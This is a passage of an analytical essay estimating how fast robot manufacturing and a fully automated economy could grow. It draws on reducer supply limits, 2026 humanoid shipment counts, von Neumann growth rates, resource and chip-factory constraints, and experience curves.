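The cap rises as suppliers expand. Denain and Rivière consider it safe to assume that reducer output will double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with current expansion plans. Quadrupling would raise the cap from 500,000 to 2 million humanoids a year, and they give a range of 1.5 to 3 million. They call this "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030 if the demand shock comes at the end of 2027. Building factories would take much of 2028, leaving about two years of production at full speed.

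With such strong demand, they think reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids. Since several waves of factories would also have to open on schedule, they call 5 to 10 million plausible and say more than 15 million would need unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. They argue that reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, because the tolerances are in micrometers rather than nanometers and the work needs no clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are also investing heavily and accepting low profit margins, as they did with solar panels and batteries. These are good reasons to expect fast growth but not any particular number, so the higher estimate is much less certain than the lower one.

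Production of other parts would also have to expand. The world currently makes enough torque sensors and high-resolution encoders (which measure joint angles) for 1.25 million humanoids a year. Building ten million a year would take eight times as many of each, and 20 times as many planetary and cycloidal reducers. Denain and Rivière caution that public data on these parts is scarce and that true output may be higher.

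Quadrupeds use the same gears as humanoids. The study's cap of 750,000 quadrupeds a year implies that each one needs four planetary reducers. Its central estimate for the end of 2030 is 8 to 15 million quadrupeds a year. Building those along with 5 to 10 million humanoids would take 62 to 120 million planetary reducers, 21 to 40 times current output. The top of this range exceeds the thirtyfold expansion, so it would be hard to reach the high estimates for both kinds of robot.

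### How many humanoids did manufacturers make in 2026?

Humanoid production kept growing quickly in 2026, but published counts of shipments in the first half of the year differ by a factor of two. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), while Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and another Chinese industry report put the number above 40,000, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

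Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a humanoid. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech reported selling 16,123 humanoids in those six months, but only 921 were full-size, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01 (2026). Counterpoint counts about a thousand for UBTech, so it evidently leaves out most of the smaller ones. Adding the 15,202 smaller robots to Counterpoint's total gives about 37,000, close to the highest count.

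These robots are very different products. UBTech's full-size humanoids brought in 590 million yuan, or about 640,000 yuan (roughly $96,000) each. PrimeBOT, another Chinese company, sells small personal robots from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000). It finished its 10,000th in November 2026, two weeks after its 5,000th, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. A count that includes small personal robots can grow very fast even if the capacity for factory work grows little.

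Humanoid counts also differ in whether they include robots on wheels. The industry alliance includes them, while Unitree leaves its wheeled two-armed robots out of its humanoid figures. Outside estimates can be well off even for a single company with a clear definition. By its own count, Unitree delivered more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and produced more than 6,500. The research firm Omdia had estimated about 4,200 deliveries, according to Shen, in *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*.

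AgiBot shipped more humanoids than any other manufacturer in the first half of 2026, according to both Counterpoint (9,700) and Smart Analytics Global (8,400). AgiBot says it had produced 20,000 in total by September (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). US companies are much smaller. Figure has delivered over 350 of its third-generation humanoids and says it went from making one a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Working around the clock at that rate, it would make 8,760 a year.

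The Chinese government's numbers are the highest. An industry ministry official said that humanoid robot production had passed 40,000 by the end of June and would exceed 100,000 in 2026, according to China.org.cn's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026). It is unclear whether the 40,000 covers six months or all years so far.

A growth rate is only meaningful if every count uses the same definition, so it is safest to follow one series. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Epoch's estimate for 2025. Counterpoint then counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). If the fourth quarter equals the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, 3.4 times the 2025 total.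 That is a doubling time of about seven months, slightly slower than the earlier trend.

Epoch's scenario also looks realistic so far. Third-quarter shipments were equivalent to 64,000 robots a year, and that rate would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

Market forecasters expect much slower growth after that. Smart Analytics Global predicts half a million shipments in 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts just over 510,000. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China, excluding robots that companies make for their own use, according to Global Times (2026). These forecasters are predicting what customers will buy, while Epoch's 1.5 to 3 million is what factories could make if demand were unlimited. The difference depends mainly on whether humanoids become good enough at physical work.

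### What the robots do

Most humanoids don't yet work in factories. Counterpoint found that entertainment, research and recording training data accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service jobs such as guiding visitors made up about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehousing 5%. At those shares, about 4,000 of 22,000 robots would go to manufacturing and warehousing. Unitree earned 73.6% of its humanoid revenue from research and education and about 9% from industry, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*.

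Smart Analytics Global says instead that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. The two firms may use different categories, since a robot that a shopping center rents for a dance show could count as either commercial or entertainment.

Performance figures from factories are rare. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes eight AgiBot robots that load, unload and move parts with an accuracy of 1 mm and tell good parts from bad ones with a 100% success rate. The success rate means little without the number of parts sorted. An accuracy of 1 mm is enough to put a part in a tray, but not to assemble the gears in Tang and colleagues' tests, which had to be within 0.25 mm of the shaft's center.

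The article presents this as real production work, but Counterpoint's third-quarter report still describes factory and warehouse deployments in general as proofs of concept, and expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027. Agility has shown the necessary reliability in some specific applications but not in general-purpose work, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. Epoch AI found that the tasks robots already do commercially, such as warehouse picking, are simpler ones that purpose-built systems handle well.

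One of the clearest published gains in speed comes from a non-humanoid robot. The Chinese company Robot++ makes magnetic robots that climb steel storage tanks, grind the coating off the welds and check them for defects. One of its engineers told Global Times that the robots finish a large spherical tank in four days without scaffolding, while human workers need 15 days to a month, which would make the robots about four to eight times as fast.

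### Could AI make human workers ten times as productive?

Factories could also increase output before capable robots arrive, if AI told human workers what to do. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI system gives each one advice, improves the factory's processes and coordinates large projects. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply a factor of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run organizations and 2 from more people doing manual work, then round the product from 12 to 10 because each number is uncertain.

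**More productive workers.** Davidson and Hadshar note that US laborers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The top wage is twice the bottom one, but only a third above the middle of the range, $19.50. Wages also depend on location and on how unpleasant the job is. The comparison within firms is better evidence, but it supports a factor of 2 only if AI can bring the average worker up to the level of the best. Advice can teach workers a better method, but not give them strength or years of manual practice. On an assembly line, a faster worker also has to wait for the slowest station. But AI might find methods that no worker uses today, which would raise the limit.

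**Better-run organizations.** The factor of 3 comes from comparing top firms with the average firm. If top firms are larger, the average worker already works at a better-than-average firm, so there is less to gain. Suppose 10% of firms are three times as productive as the average firm and employ 30% of all workers. The average worker's productivity is then 1.44 times that of the average firm, and bringing everyone up to the top level would multiply output by 2.1 instead of 3. Top firms may also have better machines, which an AI manager can't supply by giving instructions.

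**More manual workers.** If AI takes over office work, the people who did it could move to physical jobs. If half of all workers do manual work, doubling their number requires everyone else to switch. If only half of the others switch, the number of manual workers grows by a factor of 1.5. Many of those switching would have to move house, accept a different kind of job and learn it, though AI could help them learn.

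The three gains multiply only if they are independent, and the first two probably overlap. A top firm is productive partly because it hires good workers. If its workers are 1.5 times as productive as average, its organization accounts for a factor of only 2, since 1.5 × 2 = 3. Using 2 instead of 3 lowers the total from 12 to 8.

Workers also need machines. Davidson and Hadshar put labor at very roughly half the cost of producing machines and factories. A standard economic model for that case is

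output = A × √(K × L)

where A measures how well firms are organized, K is the amount of machinery and L is the amount of work people do, adjusted for their skill. All three start at 1. With twice as many workers who are each twice as productive, L is 4. If A is 3 and the machinery stays the same, output rises to 3 × √4, or 6 times its original level. With the lower organizational gain of 2, it rises to 4 times. Output reaches 12 or 8 times only after the machinery has quadrupled too, which means building many new factories.

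Factories that now run one shift a day could get part of this gain sooner by adding a second shift. That doubles the hours each machine runs, so K is effectively 2 and output rises 5.7 to 8.5 times. But supplies of steel, energy and other inputs would have to increase several times over, unless production shifted toward goods that need less of them.

The gain could be larger because productivity differs much more between countries than within one. AI could bring good management and training to factories in poor countries, where workers have had little of either. The gain would still depend on local machinery, electricity and political conditions.

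The timing looks more doubtful than the size of the gain. Growing tenfold in three years means multiplying output by 2.15 every year. During the Second World War, Soviet tank production grew slightly more slowly than that, and US fighter production grew somewhat faster. But these were single products, and the United States converted car factories to military production, whereas an entire economy has no other factories and workers to draw on.

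The robot industry is small enough that it could draw labor and machines from other industries, as weapons makers did. Epoch's estimates assume ordinary human management, so they leave out any gain from AI direction. If AI helped existing reducer plants double their output, for example by keeping the machines running through the night, the cap would rise from 500,000 to a million humanoids a year before any new reducer plant opened.

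## How fast could fully automated industry reproduce itself?

Suppose machines could do every job in factories, mines, power plants and offices, while the technology of production stayed as it is today. The limit on growth would then be how quickly machines can make more machines, which researchers can estimate from industrial statistics. By the main estimates, industry would double in size roughly every year if owners reinvested everything. These estimates don't cover when machines will be able to do all the work.

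### Two quick calculations

Davidson and Hadshar, who estimated the gains from AI-directed human workers, also made two estimates of how quickly the number of fully autonomous robots could first double.

One is the time a humanoid would take to earn back its own price. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night puts in about three times the hours, and they assume it is also twice as productive per hour as the average worker, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000,

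payback time = 100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

Davidson and Hadshar consider this 5-month doubling time too short because a robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory. A manufacturer can spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years, but if robot numbers double every year, the robots' earnings have to cover new factories much sooner. For a doubling time of T years, Davidson and Hadshar multiply the factory charge by 10/T. Suppose this charge is $20,000 of the robot's $100,000 price. A robot then has to earn 80,000 + 20,000 × 10/T dollars in T years, and it earns 240,000 × T. The two amounts are equal when T is about 1.1, so the doubling time rises from 5 months to 13.

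A five-month doubling would also require building factories in weeks, which would cost far more than building them in a year or two and might not be possible. With both corrections, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of one to two years. They then lower the estimate to a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price today.

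A payback time based on today's wages is a poor guide to how fast industry could grow. The $240,000 is what an employer would save by replacing people with the first robots. Once robots did most physical work, competition between them would push the price of an hour's labor down toward the cost of running a robot, so payback would take longer even though the robots worked just as well. Binder gets an even shorter payback time, six weeks, for a $30,000 robot that replaces labor costing $30 an hour around the clock. Such a short payback is a good reason to expect heavy investment in robots, but industry can't double in six weeks, because a robot can't build another robot without machine tools, steel and electricity.

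Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on their other calculation, which compares what manufacturers produce with what they own. In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value, after subtracting the materials and services they bought. (The text mistakenly says billions, but this doesn't affect the ratio.) If they could turn all that value into new buildings and equipment, they would duplicate what they own in 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years. The new factories would start producing before then, so growth would compound. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is 0.693 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years, though replacing worn-out machines would lengthen it.

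Davidson and Hadshar start from a doubling time of two years and make four adjustments. Slow construction and the cost of robot labor lengthen it, but running factories through the night more than offsets this. They expect excellent AI management to cut the time by a further factor of 2 to 4, to a year or less. This last factor is the largest and the least certain. The gains they estimate from AI-directed human labor would imply a factor of 6, but they lowered it because new factories are hard to build quickly.

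The text gives inconsistent estimates of how fast robots could replicate. Its summary says about once a year, but its appendix concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years". Over ten years, a one-year doubling time would produce about 100 times as many robots as a three-year one.

Davidson and Hadshar cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents, all of which have doubled about every two years. But those industries could buy steel and electricity from a much larger economy that was growing slowly. For all of industry to double, the steel mills and power plants have to double too, but the calculation for manufacturing leaves out the capital in power plants and mines.

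### The von Neumann growth rate

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) includes the whole supply chain. It uses input-output tables, which are government records of what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 US tables cover 398 industries in enough detail for this. Other government data show how much equipment and how many buildings industries own, and how fast these wear out.

An industry's output can replace goods that other industries use up, replace worn-out capital, add new capital, or go to consumers. If consumers get nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

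(I − A − D)x = gBx

- **x** is the list of every industry's yearly output, in dollars.
- **A** contains the goods each industry uses up per dollar of its output, such as the steel in a dollar's worth of cars.
- **D** contains the goods each industry needs every year to replace worn-out capital, per dollar of output.
- **B** contains the capital each industry has to own per dollar of yearly output, such as the machine tools in a car factory.
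- **I** is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so Ix is total output.

The left side is the output that remains after industries replace everything they used up or wore out. The right side is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. The two sides balance with every industry producing something at only one value of g, called the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest steady rate at which the economy can grow.

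A two-industry economy shows how the calculation works. One industry makes machines and the other makes materials. Each unit of machines uses up 0.3 units of materials. To produce one unit a year, the machine industry needs 0.8 machines and the materials industry needs 1.5. If the economy makes m machines a year, then

materials needed per year = 0.3m

machines in use = 0.8m + 1.5 × 0.3m = 1.25m

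The economy therefore adds m machines a year to a stock of 1.25m, so its growth rate g is 1/1.25 = 0.8 per year. If 10% of the machines wear out every year, g falls to 0.7 and the stock doubles in about one year (0.693/0.7).

The economy can grow this fast only with the right mix of industries. In the example, 36% of the machines must be making materials. In Binder's fastest-growing version of the US economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Today's economy would need several years to shift that far.

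The table gives the US growth rates per year. Each row adds another cost to the rows above it.

| | Factories run as they do now | Emergency operation | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With mining and fuel twice as capital-intensive | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
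| With some output going to consumers | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Emergency operation means running day and night, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. In the last column, factories never stop. Binder expects robot-run factories to fall between these two, because robots could change tools and make repairs faster than people. That gives a range of 0.59 to 0.95 before consumption, or doubling times of 14 to 9 months. The faster end is unrealistic, since machines have to cool down and robots also break.

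The first row gives a doubling time of 1.1 years with no extra shifts. Binder repeated that calculation for other rich countries using less detailed data and found rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. He left out the United Kingdom and Ireland because their figures were unreliable. The US rate in this data was 0.54, so the result doesn't depend on something unusual about American industry. An engineer commenting on Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* separately estimated that a machine shop with human workers could duplicate its equipment in about a year.

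### How cheap do robots and computers have to be?

In the second row, machines replace every worker. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, who cost $70,000 a year each. The robot body therefore costs roughly 10 cents for every dollar of yearly wages it replaces.

Replacing workers also requires computers to do their thinking. Binder uses Carlsmith's estimate that a quadrillion calculations per second is probably enough to match a human brain. At that rate, one server with eight AI chips, running around the clock, replaces about 130 workers. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply. Including the cost of the robots and computers lowers growth only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.79 per year in emergency operation. If both cost ten times as much, growth drops to 0.46 per year, and output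 doubles in 1.5 years.

A tenfold increase is a severe test for robot bodies because it allows $300,000 per robot, about three times what UBTech earned for each full-size humanoid in the first half of 2026. Those robots can't yet do most jobs, but one that can do them might cost several times as much without changing the result much.

The test for computing is weaker than it looks. In Binder's main estimate, renting the server costs about $140,000 a year and the 130 workers cost $9.1 million, so machine thinking is about 65 times cheaper than human labor. If computing costs rose tenfold, it would still be 6.5 times cheaper. AI that could do every job but cost as much as the people it replaced would fall well outside the tested range. Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude, so the true computing requirement could be far higher or lower. Binder expects the cost of any given level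 of AI ability to fall quickly, and thinks AI that initially cost as much as human labor would be much cheaper within a year. The growth estimate depends on that expectation as well as on full automation.

### Would industry run out of metals or fuel?

As industry grows, miners use up the best deposits first. Copper is the most important example among metals. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of it, nearly all still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take roughly another 800 million. According to Binder, new mines would by then have ore with 0.37% copper instead of today's 0.5%, so miners would have to dig about 1.35 times as much rock per tonne of copper.

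In an economy ten times today's size, copper ore would contain only about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms are mostly bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminum, which is far more abundant. An aluminum wire needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Iron, the main metal in machines and buildings, is plentiful enough for any growth considered here.

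Mining is a small part of the economy, so higher costs there have little effect on growth. Binder estimates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate by about 0.02.

Oil is a bigger problem. By Binder's figures, people have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels and could recover another 1.5 trillion. Doubling the world's capital would use 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, including fuel for transport during construction. Increasing capital fivefold would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, more than is left. With one doubling a year, oil would run short in two to three years. Natural gas and coal would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate.

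Industry could switch to electricity from other sources. Binder calculated growth rates for an economy powered entirely by one source, in emergency operation and before any construction delays:

| Energy source | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| Today's mix | 0.79 |
| Today's mix, with oil and gas five times as capital-intensive | 0.58 |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 |

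The solar figure is probably too high, because emergency operation means running factories all night and four hours of storage won't last that long. Binder acknowledges that the calculation also leaves out transmission lines and backup power.

These results make the low end of Binder's final range look optimistic for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels. The main table only doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel, which gives a growth rate of 0.70 per year before construction delays, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for full electrification. Delays reduce the 0.70 to 0.59, or by about 16%. The same percentage reduction would lower the electrified economy's growth rate to around 0.4, a doubling time of about 1.7 years. That fits Binder's later statement that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

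### Construction delays

A half-built factory produces nothing, and waiting costs more when the economy is growing fast. In the two-industry example without wear, suppose every machine takes a year to deliver and install. The machines that start work today were finished a year ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−g). For a delay of L years, the growth rate becomes

g = 0.8 × e^(−gL)

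With a one-year delay (L = 1), the growth rate g falls from 0.8 to 0.49. Delays also limit the benefit of better machines. Doubling each machine's output would raise g from 0.8 to 1.6 with no delay, but only from 0.49 to 0.75 with the one-year delay.

Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because materials arrive throughout construction, their average wait is about half the building time, so a six-month delay corresponds to a project that takes about a year. Most factories now take one to two years to build. Binder also tried an average building delay of two years, equivalent to four years of construction. With no added mining costs and no equipment delay, growth fell from 0.79 to 0.49 per year, a doubling time of 1.4 years. Slow construction alone would therefore still leave growth far above today's rate.

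Using only two delays could still hide problems in particular industries. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry its own construction time and adds a startup period for complicated plants such as chip factories. The result is 0.68, compared with 0.63 from the simpler method, again before mining costs. But this version allows no time for permits and assumes that robots match the fastest construction anyone has demonstrated. It also leaves out waiting lists, such as the years customers now wait for a large transformer that takes about three months to make.

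### Can chip factories keep up?

Computer chips are the hardest test for these estimates, because robots need them and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Binder's data are also weak here, because the tables record purchases for 398 industries but the capital figures cover only about 70 broader groups. Chip factories therefore get the same capital per dollar of output as the average maker of computers and electronics, even though they are among the most expensive factories in the world.

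In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory expects slow growth even with capable humanoid robots and AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. With both, the engineer expects capacity for advanced chips to grow by only 17% to 18% a year over the next two to three years, compared with 14% without them. At the faster rate, capacity would take more than four years to double.

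The engineer gives several reasons:

- A new chip factory takes two to four years to build.
- Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Assembling one takes four to five months, and ASML's suppliers would have to expand before it could make many more.
- A silicon wafer can take months to pass through the thousands of steps in a factory.
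- Engineers have to process real wafers, look for defects, adjust the equipment and repeat. For the most advanced chips, this has usually taken one to two years.
- Humanoids would add little, because machines already do nearly everything in these factories except maintenance and repairs.

The defects are a version of the reality gap, because no simulator predicts well how the steps interact.

The growth figure is much less reliable than these reasons. The engineer calls it a guess based on experience, and the essay gives ASML's output as about 65 machines per quarter in one place and about 65 per year in another. The figure also covers only the next few years, while Binder's rates describe an economy already reorganized around making machines.

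Long delays in chipmaking would not necessarily stop such an economy, because it could start building chip factories years before it needed them. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, money tied up in an unfinished factory for four years could otherwise have grown by a factor of e^(0.6 × 4), or about 11, so each factory would in effect cost about 11 times as much. That is close to the increase in Binder's tenfold test, where output could still double in 1.5 years even though the cost of robots was raised too. The first factories may not be hard to fund either, since *Thoughts on the AI buildout* reports that building chip factories costs little compared with what customers already pay for AI hardware.

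A limit on how many factories can be built at once would be far more serious than a delay. If ASML's suppliers could double their output only every four years, and every robot needed the same amount of advanced computing, the number of working robots could also double only every four years once existing chips were in use. Robots that needed less computing, or could run on older kinds of chip, would loosen this limit. Binder's calculation can't rule out such a limit, because it assumes that any industry can expand as fast as the rest if it gets enough machines and materials.

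### Who would buy the output?

The rates so far assume that people reinvest all output. In a comment on their own estimate, Davidson points out that the world now reinvests only about 20% of its output, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued. With the same slowdown, Binder's growth rates of 0.59 to 0.95 per year would give doubling times of about four to six years.

Binder estimates consumption with a standard economic model, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later:

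growth rate = (g − ρ) / η

Here g is the von Neumann rate, and ρ is how much less people value the future for each year they have to wait. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When η is higher, people who expect to be rich soon see less reason to save now. Binder's results match ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5. With those values, a von Neumann rate of 0.59 gives output growth of about 0.32 per year, which doubles output in 2.2 years, and a rate of 0.95 gives growth of 0.57, which doubles it in 1.2 years.

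Nobody knows whether people would save as this model predicts. In a fast-growing economy, most of the output is machines, steel and buildings, and the customers are other companies that are expanding. These companies will keep buying as long as they expect someone to want the final products, so factories can keep finding customers even though consumers can't use twice as many goods every year forever.

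Binder thinks demand would last for a while, since giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough for three doublings. Competition between countries could keep investment high for longer. If two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years.

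People might choose fast growth for these reasons, but the reasons aren't evidence that they will. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

A growth rate of 0.59 means that output rises by 80% a year, which has no close historical precedent. South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13% a year at its fastest, and China's electricity production grew by about 14% a year from 2004 to 2007, according to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*. But both countries needed people to run every new factory, a limit that Binder's calculation removes.

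Removing most human labor might at first speed up growth nearly as much as removing all of it. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, so production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. At Binder's growth rates before consumption, that would take three to five years. But this works only if the freed workers can learn the remaining task. If it were repairing lithography machines, for example, production could run short of trained people much sooner.

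## How much faster could production grow if AI also improves the technology?

The doubling time of about a year assumes that industry keeps today's production methods. AI could shorten it by designing robots with fewer parts, or power plants that need less steel. But each improvement has to work in real hardware, and testing hardware takes time no matter how fast the AI thinks.

### AI in hardware engineering

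AI can already help with very detailed designs. For Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder used Claude Opus 4.7 to help design a solar power system that could reproduce quickly. The design lists the mass and energy required for every layer of the panels and for the cables, converters and batteries. Claude Opus 4.8 then worked out the lightest plant for each of 36 manufacturing processes.

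Nobody has built this system. The biggest open question about its batteries is whether their catalyst can last the required year, or 8,760 hours. Researchers have demonstrated it for only hundreds of hours.

AI-generated designs can also fail simpler tests, as the unstable robot bases did in Ma and colleagues' benchmark. In chipmaking, the Samsung engineer expects only a small speedup from AI, partly because the most advanced chips need one to two years of trials on real wafers.

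By Amdahl's formula, a motor that takes six months to design and six months to test can be ready at most twice as fast, however quickly AI designs it. Engineers could shorten the tests with a simulator they trusted to predict wear, so the reality gap limits hardware design as well as robot training. Products such as aircraft also need certification, and Binder's growth estimates don't include the time this takes.

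### Experience curves

Manufacturers also improve their methods by making more of a product. An experience curve is the observed fall in a product's unit cost each time its cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles:

cost = c₀ × (n/n₀)^(−1/k)

Here n is cumulative production, c₀ is the cost when cumulative production is n₀, and k is the number of times cumulative production must double to halve the cost. If k is 3, each doubling cuts the cost by 21%.

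Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy curve for robots, so they collected values of k from other sectors:

| Sector | Doublings that halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware industries | 1 to 2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips | 0.2 |

They conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If a robot takes half as much work and machinery to build, the same robots and factories can build twice as many robots each year.

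The k of 0.2 for chips would mean that costs fall by 97% with every doubling. A commenter objected that chip costs usually fall by 20% to 30%, which makes k about 2 to 3. The two figures measure different things, because the 0.2 comes from a study that counts cumulative research spending instead of units made. The 3 for the whole economy comes from the same study, so applying it to robots assumes that total research effort doubles whenever the number of robots does. Davidson and Hadshar consider this assumption roughly reasonable.

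In the middle case, with k = 3 and a first doubling time of one year, growth speeds up like this:

| Doublings | Time for each | Total time at the end | Robots, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 months | 3 years | 8 |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 years | 64 |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 years | 512 |
| 10 to 12 | 6.5 weeks | 5.6 years | 4,096 |

If this continued forever, the total time would be

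3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 6 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, which is impossible, so some physical limit has to stop the acceleration before then. With k = 1 the sum is two years, and with k = 5 it is ten. (If costs fell smoothly instead of in steps, the middle case would reach its impossible end after 4.3 years.)

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit the number of robots. If robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be about 100 trillion of them. Reaching that number from the roughly 100,000 humanoids that existed when they wrote would take 30 doublings. By then, the doubling time would be less than nine hours in the middle case and less than a second with k = 1. The second figure is implausible, which casts doubt on the first, because both extend the same kind of curve far beyond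 any data.

One weakness is that robots are made mostly of materials and parts that industry has produced for a long time. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 humanoids doubles the experience of building humanoids but adds almost nothing to the experience of making steel or electric motors. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other kind of equipment could improve more slowly and hold back growth. If a tenth of a robot's cost never fell, robots could become at most ten times cheaper, and a one-year doubling time could shrink to five weeks but no further.

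Falling costs also don't always let machines reproduce faster. Binder calculated how fast the US economy could have grown in past decades if labor had been free, and found that this hypothetical rate has more than halved since 1947. Technology improved enormously, but manufacturers used it mainly to replace workers with machinery. That makes products cheaper when workers are expensive, but it also increases the amount of machinery that an automated economy has to copy. Engineers in such an economy would try to use less machinery rather than less labor, and past experience curves don't show how quickly they would succeed.

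### Would superintelligent AI learn more from each robot?

The curves describe what human engineers have achieved. In the comments on *The industrial explosion*, one reader argued that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would have a steeper curve because it would need fewer experiments, and so fewer doublings of production, to halve costs.

Davidson expected a one-time gain instead. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot as people do, doubling production would have the same effect as multiplying it by 20. Costs would drop suddenly, then keep falling along the same curve as before. A permanently steeper curve would require the AI's advantage to keep growing, from 10 times as much learning per robot to more than 1,000 times, and Davidson saw no reason to expect that.

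The commenter asked whether the argument also worked in reverse, so that ten-year-olds running a robot company would match Tesla's costs after building ten times as many robots. Davidson thought the children would more likely stop improving eventually, and that human engineers might also reach a plateau that superintelligent AI could pass. The commenter replied that an advantage does keep growing once one side stops improving. For example, modern engineers can calculate the forces on a rope bridge and build one that works on the first try, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson then granted that AI might find ways of developing technology that multiply learning by 10,000, and that such a gain could look like a steeper curve if it arrived gradually.

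In the middle case, the two positions lead to similar totals. A tenfold gain in learning would make every doubling after the first about 2.2 times faster (the cube root of 10), cutting the total from six years to about 3.3. If AI instead halved k to 1.5, the total would fall to three years.

The larger question is whether AI could learn ten times as much from each robot. Engineers can calculate the forces on a rope bridge, but not yet how a gearbox will wear or where a new chip process will leave defects. Even superintelligent AI would need physical trials for those problems, though it might need fewer than engineers do.

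### Redesigning production for robots

Industry could also speed up without inventing anything. Binder points out that today's production methods suit human workers at human wages, and expects an automated economy to grow considerably faster once it can change them. His calculations combine several changes:

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's, with robots as the workers | 0.68 | 12 months |
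| Without things that only people need | 0.88 | 9 months |
| With better management, short-lived equipment and more robot labor as well | 1.28 to 1.41 | About 6 months |
| With some methods from past decades, in place of the extra robot labor | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

All four rows assume that factories run day and night, that construction is as fast as anyone has demonstrated, and that consumers get nothing.

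Binder is most confident about the second row. A company without human workers doesn't need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs, and office buildings account for the largest savings.

Better management adds only a little. Plants at the 90th percentile of their industry get about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, but Binder assumes AI could close only about a third of this gap. Part of the gain would come from saving labor, which robots have already made cheap.

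Short-lived equipment matters more. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so the machine is a negligible part of industry for nearly all of that time. It therefore makes sense to build a lighter machine that wears out sooner. But the higher figure in the third row relies on Claude's estimates of how much lighter engineers could make each kind of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates.

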